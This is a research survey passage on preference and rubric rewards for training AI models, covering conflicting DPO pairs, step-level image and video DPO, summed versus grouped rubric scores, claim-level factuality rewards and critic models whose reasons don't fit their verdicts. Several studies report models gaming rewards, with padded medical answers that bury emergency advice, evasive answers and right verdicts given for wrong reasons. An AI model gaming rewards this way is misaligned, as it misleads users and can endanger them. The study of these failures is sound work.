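Selection clearly beat both random choice and training on all pairs, and it was more robust to conflicts in the data. Raising the share of conflicts from 10% to 30% lowered the Llama model's result from 21.1% to 16.4% with all pairs, but only from 26.1% to 24.7% with selection.

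Down-weighting did almost as well as selection for the Llama model. In direct comparisons on five other sets of requests, it did about as well as selection for both models. Conflicting pairs may therefore contain something useful, though training on them takes more compute. For the Llama model, down-weighting took 42 GPU hours and selection took 19.

### Errors or trade-offs?

Dropping conflicts makes sense if they are mostly mistakes. The paper assumes this in its definition, which attributes conflicts mainly to poor data and not to real trade-offs between aspects. The experiments don't test that assumption, because the researchers created the conflicts themselves. They paired the response that had the highest average rating with a random alternative, then labeled the pair by one randomly chosen aspect. This created a conflict whenever the alternative was better on that aspect.

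A label that compares two responses on a single aspect can be accurate. Suppose a user asks for the population of a town in 1840 and no reliable figure exists. One response admits this, and the other gives a confident estimate with useful context. A rater could correctly judge the first more honest and the second more helpful. The error arises when DPO treats either judgment as a judgment about the whole response.

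The paper's second dataset, HelpSteer, makes the assumption harder to defend. It has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A response can be more verbose than another and also worse, so verbosity and overall quality are bound to conflict sometimes, even with perfect raters.

In another experiment, training on the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse, but this is weak evidence that conflicting data is bad. By design, the labels on those pairs conflict with most of the other aspects, so a model that learns from them will get worse on most aspects whether the labels are errors or trade-offs.

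A better test would be to have several people rate the conflicting pairs again. Conflicts caused by random mistakes would often disappear, leaving those caused by trade-offs. Without such a test, the results support only the narrower conclusion that a label for one aspect is a poor substitute for an overall preference when the labels for other aspects conflict with it. A developer who drops all the conflicting pairs also loses the examples that could teach a model how to balance honesty against helpfulness.

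### Conflicts in images

Diffusion models, which produce most AI images, start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Early steps settle the layout, and later ones add fine detail. Diffusion-DPO, the usual way to apply DPO to these models, applies people's preference between two finished images to every denoising step. A good early layout in a rejected image is therefore penalized along with the badly drawn hands.

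*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a reward model that can judge the noisy intermediate images that a diffusion model produces. The final version was trained on a third of a collection of about 512,000 pairs of finished images in which people had picked a winner. During training, the researchers added the same amount of noise to both images and kept the original label. That label becomes wrong if the winner has better detail but matches the prompt less well, because the noise hides the detail and the loser then looks better.

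The researchers scored the images automatically to see how often winners had such weaknesses. Nearly half of the winners scored lower than the loser on aesthetics, and about 40% scored lower on matching the prompt. Over 70% scored lower on at least one of the two.

That figure depends as much on the automatic scores as on the images. A score unrelated to people's preferences would rate the winner lower about half of the time, and the aesthetic score did so nearly that often. If the two scores were independent and rated the winner lower 50% and 40% of the time, 70% of winners would be lower on at least one. Many of these apparent conflicts may simply be due to a weak automatic score that didn't match a person's preference.

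The researchers still found that filtering helped. They required the winner to score at least as well as the loser on two measures of how well it matched the prompt, and tried three rules for the aesthetic score. For each rule, they trained a reward model on the remaining pairs and used it to train an image model:

| Aesthetic rule for the winner | Pairs kept | Aesthetic score | Prompt matching (GenEval) | General preference (PickScore) |
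|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering at all | 100% | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| At least as good as the loser | 20% | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| At most 0.5 points worse | 33% | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| At most 1 point worse | 39% | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

The strictest rule removed the most conflicts but didn't give the best model overall. The resulting images were attractive but matched their prompts less well than those from the two looser rules, because the reward model had learned to focus on appearance. The researchers chose the middle rule. Filtering data on several aspects in effect sets how much weight each one gets, even if the developer only means to remove bad data.

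Once the reward model is ready, training compares individual denoising steps. The image model starts from one noisy image and generates four candidates for the next, slightly less noisy one. The candidates with the highest and lowest reward model scores become a preference pair if their scores differ by enough. Both come from the same noisy image, so earlier steps get no credit or blame, just as a shared opening gets none when two texts are compared.

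On GenEval, the older of two image models scored 42.6 before training, 43.8 after Diffusion-DPO and 48.4 after the new method. The newer model scored 49.4, 57.8 and 59.3. Some of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO may come from training on fresh images from the model, since Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed collection. The early, noisy steps of image generation mattered most, and training on them alone gave the older model a score of 48.3, almost the same as training on all steps.

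### Conflicts in video

*DenseDPO* found that in over 60% of its video pairs, each video was better in some segments and worse in others. A single label for the whole pair would train the model away from the losing video's better segments and toward the winning video's worse ones.

Segments are hard to compare if the two videos show different movements. In the usual procedure, a model generates both videos from separate random noise, so a dancer may be turning in one while standing still in the other. People also tend to prefer the video with less motion, because it has fewer visible glitches, and DPO then teaches the model to generate less motion.

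*DenseDPO* addresses both problems by starting from a real video. It adds noise to two copies and has the model restore them, which gives two videos with similar motion but different details. Annotators can compare these segment by segment. If video A wins three segments and video B wins two, the model learns from A in those three and from B in the other two.

With a third as much labelled data as ordinary DPO, this method produced much better motion and did about as well on visual quality, consistency over time and matching the prompt. The aligned pairs and the segment labels could both have contributed to the better motion, since the aligned pairs alone remove the bias towards still videos. The shorter comparisons also suit automatic judges. A GPT model labelled segments about as accurately as reward models built for the task, and training on its labels worked nearly as well as training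 on human labels.

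## What if criteria or claims are scored separately and added up?

Developers often use rubrics to provide the reward for reinforcement learning on requests that have no answer key. If the reward is the sum of the rubric scores, a response that fails the most important criterion can make up the loss by meeting several minor ones.

### Two ways to total a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. For each medical or scientific question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

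In explicit aggregation, the judge gives each criterion a separate verdict $c_j$, which is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights $w_j$ were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response and the full list of criteria, then gives the whole output a single score from 1 to 10.

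One of their rubrics shows how adding up scores can go wrong. It grades answers to the question of how much bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3.

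Suppose one response recommends double the safe dose but meets every other criterion. It scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. Another response gives the right dose, explains why a partial correction is safer and mentions the risk of going faster, but leaves out the calculation and the patient's details. It scores 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49, so the response with the dangerous dose has the higher total.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward, and implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to inspect but brittle and hard to tune. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Implicit aggregation improved the score by up to a relative 31% over training on a judge's 1-to-10 score without a rubric.

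Part of that gain came from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a follow-up on 1,000 of the conversations, a model trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer scored 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge had only the reference answer, 32.0% when it had a rubric written without the reference, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on the reference.

### Higher scores, worse answers

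In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a weighted sum made medical advice worse while the rubric score went up. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions that typically had about 30 criteria each. They then measured two things on HealthBench:

- **Rubric coverage** is the score on detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training was meant to raise.
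- **Appropriateness** is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These concern the main decision, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model answered with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them is that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

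Two model judges also compared whole answers without seeing any rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, one judge preferred the untrained model's answer 65.7% of the time and the other 93.6%. Training on part-level judgments had therefore created cases where the trained model's answer did better on the checklist but worse as a whole.

### Why easy criteria come first

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response meets criterion $i$. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

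$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising any $p_i$ by 10 percentage points increases the reward in proportion to $w_i$, however hard the criterion is to meet. Suppose that reminding the user to drink water and correctly deciding whether the case is an emergency have equal weights. The model can already write the reminder, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that it often gets wrong. It can therefore raise its reward much faster by adding reminders than by improving its decisions.

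This explains why the model might neglect hard criteria, but not why its answers became worse than before training. Failing a hard criterion never raises a summed score. The decline probably came from the added material, which buried the important advice and which no criterion penalized.

The researchers checked these incentives before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They did this for the sum and for two alternatives, one that puts the same criteria into all-or-nothing groups and one called ProRubric that also rewrites them:

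| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase shouldn't change the reward, so differences of about one point are probably noise. When the scores are added up, an answer that lost its most important advice but named one more item would score about 6 points higher. A needless test didn't lower the score because no criterion ruled it out.

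Deleting the key advice also lowered scores only slightly under the other two rules, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the group containing that advice, so the deletion couldn't lower their score for that group any further.

### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

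$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ is their total weight. The verdict $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$, or avoids the fault when the criterion describes one, and 0 otherwise.

Under the grouped rule, the model gains more from completing a group than from meeting scattered criteria, so different improvements become worth making. Suppose four equally weighted criteria form a group with 20% of the total weight, and the model meets each one independently. Under a sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion by 10 percentage points always adds 0.5 points to the expected reward. Under the grouped rule, the same improvement adds 1.46 points if the chance of meeting each of the other three is 90%, but only 0.05 points if that chance is 30%.

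A language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends in a failure clause, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. The judge gives each description one verdict, so in practice nobody multiplies separate verdicts.

These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
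|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the wording of the criteria unchanged, scoring them in groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving the whole list a single score recovered nearly 40%. Making the responses 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Giving critical criteria more weight didn't help either.

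ProRubric did no better here than the simpler whole-list score (Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation). With an 8-billion-parameter model, the whole-list score did slightly better, at 47.6 against 45.8. ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science questions, where it raised a similar measure by 7.5 points over the sum, while methods that kept the original criteria raised it by at most 3.2. All-or-nothing credit also seems unnecessary, since a version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3 on the medical questions.

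No version of the reward brought appropriateness back near the untrained model's level without giving up most of the gain in coverage. One reason is that ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the group for recognizing an emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, so a response could fail that group, pass the other three and still earn 75% of the reward.

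The same model did better on these medical measures when the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate existing responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, and its appropriateness was 66.3. Choosing examples by rubric score therefore caused no visible harm, while optimizing a summed score did. But imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by 12 points.

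### Is the sum to blame, or the list?

Earlier work by Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. Some of the results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* support that view. Adding one criterion to every list, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. This comparison favors the extra criterion, because it asks for nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Even so, a developer can apparently improve a summed reward either by changing the formula or by adding a missing criterion. The two changes also work together, since ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1.

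Models did all the scoring, so the size of the damage is less certain than its direction. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). On complex responses, its agreement was 0.45, versus 0.57 for physicians. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness dropped by 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

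The effect also depended on the subject. On four general criteria, such as adapting to the user's situation, training on summed scores lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing.

On the science questions, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons of whole answers. But when it scored four criteria separately, it scored the trained model 12 to 13 points lower, mainly because the answers contained unnecessary or repeated material. When comparing whole answers, the judge could decide that completeness was worth the extra length, whereas avoiding redundancy always counted for a quarter of the total in the separate scores. Readers who want a thorough survey might agree with the comparisons, while those who want a quick answer might agree with the separate scores.

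### Gates and dependencies

A more direct way to protect essential criteria is to withhold the whole reward when a response fails one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gate for questions about images. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum. Like the minimum rule for step scores, the gate keeps good parts from making up for a critical failure. With this gate, the response with double the safe dose of bicarbonate would score 0 instead of 0.81.

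Depending on the training data, a model trained with this reward averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 visual benchmarks than one rewarded for final answers alone. The method had other new features, such as using programs to check criteria where possible. The researchers didn't test the gate separately, so it may have contributed little.

A gate also makes the judge's mistakes do more damage, because one wrong verdict can remove all the credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a softer rule called GEAR. It is based on the fact that some criteria make sense only if others hold. For example, using evidence well deserves less credit if the facts are wrong, and leaving out a medical disclaimer is a fault only in a response that gives medical advice.

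Before training, GEAR records these dependencies in a graph for each rubric. It then reduces the score of any criterion whose conditions the response doesn't meet:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria it depends on, and $\hat{q}_i$ is the adjusted score. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of its credit that criterion $i$ keeps if condition $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without the condition. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

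Suppose a response scores 0.9 for its use of evidence, a criterion that depends strongly on factual accuracy. If the response also scores 0.9 for accuracy, its adjusted evidence score is $0.9 \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.83$. If it scores only 0.1 for accuracy, the adjusted score falls to 0.25.

Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks. These are average scores over three benchmarks:

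| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into each criterion, then a plain sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the criteria produced about half of GEAR's improvement, so unclear criteria were part of the problem. People preferred the responses from models trained with GEAR in 72.9% of the blind comparisons that had a winner.

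Hard gates did worse than a plain sum, whereas the all-or-nothing groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did better than a plain sum. The two studies used different data and judges, and the structure of the rules may also matter. In a chain of hard gates, one mistaken verdict can cancel the credit for several other criteria, and a response that misses a condition gets no partial credit for what follows.

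### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even if every criterion has the same weight, some may influence the reward much more than others. Many judges give a continuous score, the log of how much more likely they are to answer "yes" than "no" when asked whether a response meets a criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between the average score of responses that meet it and the average score of those that don't:

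$$g_k = \bar{D}_k^{\text{met}} - \bar{D}_k^{\text{unmet}}$$

$D_{ik}$ is the judge's score for response $i$ on criterion $k$, and the bars mark its average over the responses that actually meet the criterion and over those that don't. Suppose a judge gives an average of +10 to responses in the right format and −10 to the others, but only +2 to responses with sound reasoning and −2 to those with unsound reasoning. The gains (the differences between these averages) are 20 and 4, so format counts five times as much as reasoning in a sum with equal weights.

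Fan and colleagues tried to correct for unequal gains by dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, but the rankings got worse, even though they used the true labels to calculate the gains exactly. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. The division also magnifies errors. An error of 2 points is a tenth of the gain for format but half of the gain for reasoning, so the divided reasoning scores are five times as noisy as the format scores.

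Their alternative is to limit extreme scores. For each group of responses, the method sorts all the scores, divides them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each, $c_-$ and $c_+$. It then moves any score outside this range to the nearest end:

$$h_{ik} = \min\left(c_+, \max\left(c_-, D_{ik}\right)\right)$$

Suppose response A meets the first two of three criteria and scores 5, 5 and −5. Response B meets only the third and scores −5, −5 and 18. B has the higher sum, 8 to 5, because the judge was very confident that B meets the third criterion. Replacing each score with the median of its cluster, −5 or 5, changes B's 18 to 5, and A wins 5 to −5.

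Clipping raised the share of exact rankings from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B. Using a better judge helped more, raising the share to 84.9% without clipping and 85.4% with clipping. Clipping made a larger difference in training. A model that started at 43.3 on WritingBench, a test of practical and creative writing, reached 45.8 with the plain sum and 52.2 with clipping.

In the ranking tests, the correct order was defined by the number of criteria each response met. Clipping therefore makes the reward a more accurate count of criteria met, but it doesn't help when the worse response meets more of them, as with the bicarbonate doses.

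### Treating a rubric like an exam

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, since some questions reveal more about ability than others. Their version, RRT, does the same for the quality of a response:

$$P(\text{response } i \text{ meets criterion } j) = \Phi\left(a_j(z_i - b_j)\right)$$

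Here $z_i$ is the response's overall quality, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, and $a_j$ is the criterion's discrimination, or how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z_i$ that best fits the response's verdicts, given a prior assumption that most responses are close to average.

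Suppose two criteria have average difficulty ($b_j = 0$), but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has a discrimination of 0.2. A response of quality 0.5 meets the first criterion 84% of the time, and a response of quality −0.5 meets it 16% of the time. For the second criterion, the figures are 54% and 46%. Meeting the first criterion is much stronger evidence of quality, so it affects the reward more.

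On four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks, models trained with RRT met an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria than models trained with GRPO and a weighted sum. RRT can also be used to select which criteria are worth checking, and with half as many checks, its average stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full checking. Yazdani and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the 1.7-point gain.

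RRT assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality. That may be reasonable for a physics problem, but appropriateness and coverage moved in opposite directions in the medical study. A criterion can also be vital without predicting how a response does on the others. If responses that recommend the safe dose are otherwise no better than those that don't, the dose criterion will have low discrimination and therefore little effect on the reward.

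### The case for judging one criterion at a time

Despite these problems, separate scores can be better than a single score for the whole list, because a single score doesn't show which change improved a response. Suppose one story has a better plot than another but worse dialogue, and the judge gives both 6 out of 10. The model being trained learns nothing from comparing those scores, whereas separate judgments would favour the first story's plot and the second's dialogue.

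Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, make this argument and test a method based on it. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of responses to a prompt on one criterion at a time. A response's score on a criterion is the share of these comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 updates. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the earlier ones divide the other half equally, so with four active criteria each earlier one has a weight of 1/6.

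Three professional annotators, who each judged 500 pairs of stories, preferred those from the model trained with this method to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On an automatic test of short fiction, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a single score for the whole rubric. Training with this method improved the original model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on the single score.

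The comparisons between responses also contributed to these gains, so Motwani and colleagues tested that feature and the gradual introduction of criteria separately:

| Training | Short fiction: win rate | HealthBench: improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole rubric | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6% | not reported |
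| Both | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the health improvement comes from adding criteria gradually, while most of the fiction improvement comes from comparing responses. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge can score health criteria reliably on their own. It is easier to check whether a response lists a drug's side effects than whether a story has a clear plot. The argument for judging criteria separately is therefore best supported when the criteria are easy to check.

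Their experiments also show the danger of relying on one criterion. When they trained models on a single criterion for fiction, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 updates, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 and then declined. The method adds a new criterion at about that point.

The health results don't show the decline reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, even though this method also adds up separate scores. The choice of criteria may explain the difference. Motwani and colleagues used 13 general criteria based on HealthBench's own rubrics, instead of a new list of about 30 for each question. A model can't meet a general criterion just by naming an item, and the training criteria were closer to the test criteria. Adding separate scores may therefore be safe when the criteria are few, broad and close to what users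 want.

### Rewarding true claims

Methods that check a text claim by claim, such as FactScore, usually score it by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Using that share as a reward can favour short or evasive answers over useful ones.

Suppose a user asks about a scientist's life. Response A makes two claims, both true: the person was a scientist and lived in Europe. Response B makes 20 specific claims, of which 18 are true. If the score is the fraction of claims that are true, A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.9, although most readers would learn far more from B. If GRPO compares only these two, it makes every token of A more likely and every token of B less likely, including those in B's 18 true claims.

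The incentive to say less is general. Suppose an answer has $n$ claims, of which $s$ are true on average, and the model could add one that has a probability $p$ of being true. The expected share changes from $s/n$ to

$$\frac{s+p}{n+1}$$

Adding a claim raises the expected share of true claims only if its probability of being true, $p$, is greater than the current share, $s/n$. A model whose claims are on average 90% likely to be true therefore raises its expected share by leaving out any claim that is less than 90% likely to be true. Dropping those claims raises the average, so the next most doubtful claims then fall below it. The expected share is highest when the model states only the claim most likely to be true.

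A developer could instead add 1 point for each true claim and subtract $c$ points for each false one. An extra claim then raises the expected reward if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should include any claim it is more than 50% sure of, and with $c = 4$, any claim it is more than 80% sure of. The threshold no longer rises as the answer improves. But this rule rewards padding, because every obvious or irrelevant true claim earns another point. Response A could outscore B by listing enough facts about Europe.

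In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on human feedback to score answers to complex questions, then combined the scores to train a language model. One scored short passages for relevance, another scored sentences for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. The relevance reward favoured short answers and the completeness reward favoured long ones, so the weights on the three rewards partly determined how much the language model wrote.

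In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen and colleagues used an automatic claim checker as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the reasoning model learned to give evasive answers that were less detailed or less relevant. They then rewarded a combination of the share of claims that were true, the amount of detail, and the relevance of the answer. On six sets of factual questions, this reduced the rate of false or unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points. The answers also contained 23% more detail and were no less helpful overall.

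## What if a critic's reasons do not support its verdict?

A critique model describes in ordinary language what is wrong with a response. A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, writes objections to both, and then names the better response. The same model therefore makes both the part-level judgments (the objections) and the whole-output judgment (the verdict). No aggregation rule connects them, so the verdict need not follow from the objections.

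Developers usually train these models with GRPO and give a reward of 1 when the verdict matches a human preference label. A right verdict with bad reasons is then the critic's version of a flawed positive. It is much easier to produce than one in mathematics, where a problem has countless possible answers, because a critic that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a critic's verdict comes with a flawed critique. A critique counted as flawed if its main arguments didn't match a human critique closely enough. Right verdicts came with flawed critiques at a rate of 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though this was very rare on mathematics problems. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, but that result is partly built into the measure.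 Human critiques argue for the response the person chose, so a critique that argues for the other response can hardly match.

### Contrary reasons and irrelevant reasons

Suppose a critic finds a serious calculation error in response A and one clumsy sentence in response B, then picks A. Its reasons favor B. Because the reasons and the verdict appear in the same text, a reader can spot the conflict without knowing which response is better.

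Irrelevant reasons are harder to detect. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply comforts the user and offers some advice, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The critic correctly prefers the comforting reply, but only because its bulleted list is easy to scan. That reason is true and favours the winner, but it has little to do with why the reply is better. Catching this requires a standard for what matters in the comparison.

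A careful critic also mentions the winner's weaknesses, so a single reason against the verdict is not a fault in itself. The reasons fail to support the verdict when, on balance, they favour the other response.

In the usual training setup, the model learns only from the critic's verdict. The reasons still matter because they may show what the verdict depends on. If the critic really chooses responses for their bulleted lists, the model will learn to write bulleted lists.

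### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared critics' reasons with people's. The human reasons came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, dropped vague ones and merged duplicates, which gave 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each.

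A critic then lists its five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another language model scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1. The critic's "rationale consistency" on one comparison is

$$\frac{1}{|R_h|}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human points, $s_{ij}$ is the match between human point $i$ and the critic's reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a pairing of points with reasons that uses each at most once. Without that limit, one broad reason such as "B follows the instructions better" could count as a match for several points.

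In one comparison, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips. People chose response B over response A. They noted that A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the length limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the four human points, including B's omission, but o3-mini's matched none. It praised B's emoji and the heading that promised fewer than 100 characters, but didn't check the length.

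Over the whole benchmark, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini scored almost 50% lower on matching human reasons. The best models scored only around 0.4. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Wang and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a critic gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term normally refers to a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, but their experiments don't test for intent to deceive.

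### Multiplying the two scores

To train a better critic, Wang and colleagues multiplied a score for the reasons by the usual reward for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the critic's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the critic gives three reasons. If the first and third match, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If the second and third match, the score is $(1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29$. The score is therefore higher when the matching reasons come earlier.

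The critic's score is the product of one factor for its verdict and one for its reasons, so it is zero if the verdict is wrong or if no reason matches.

Multiplying the scores raised consistency from 25% to 37% on HelpSteer3, while rewarding the verdict alone lowered it:

| Rationale consistency | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
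| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

On creative writing, which comes from a different group of annotators, the method mostly prevented a decline. It also improved the critics' verdicts compared with verdict-only training. A 14-billion-parameter critic's score rose from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between responses, and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench, which tests harder knowledge and reasoning. A 30-billion-parameter critic's score rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench.

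Under verdict-only training, the share of the critics' reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other also rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the critic started giving verdicts that didn't fit its reasons. Rewarding only one of the two therefore seems to produce reasons that don't support the verdict, either because they are irrelevant or because they contradict it.

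In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently trained two other critics with the Qwen team's method and got less favourable results. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller critic averaged 65.9% with either this method or verdict-only training, while the larger averaged 66.6% with this method and 67.4% with verdict-only training. Language models that learned from the larger critic did no better than those that learned from its verdict-only version. However, the Qwen method needs human explanations, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons available to verdict-only training. It may still be better per example, but a developer with a lot of preference data that lacks explanations might gain nothing from it.

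Li and colleagues try to extend the human explanations to the remaining data. A second model learns from them to list the points a good critique should cover, then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points of each kind, the score for the reasons is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With three matched points, one missing point gives a score of 0.86 and one incorrect point gives 0.75, so an incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. A right verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of $q$, and a wrong one earns 0. Unlike the product, this formula still rewards a right verdict whose reasons don't match. The two critics averaged 69.2% and 70.3%. A language model trained with the larger critic scored 87.1% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with 83.7% when trained with the verdict-only critic.

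### Judges that look equally good

Lai and colleagues found that checking a critic's reasons can reveal a problem that its accuracy does not show. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, chose the right response 74.1% and 74.7% of the time on HelpSteer3. But their reasons missed the decisive difference in 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Lai and colleagues also used each judge to train a copy of the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

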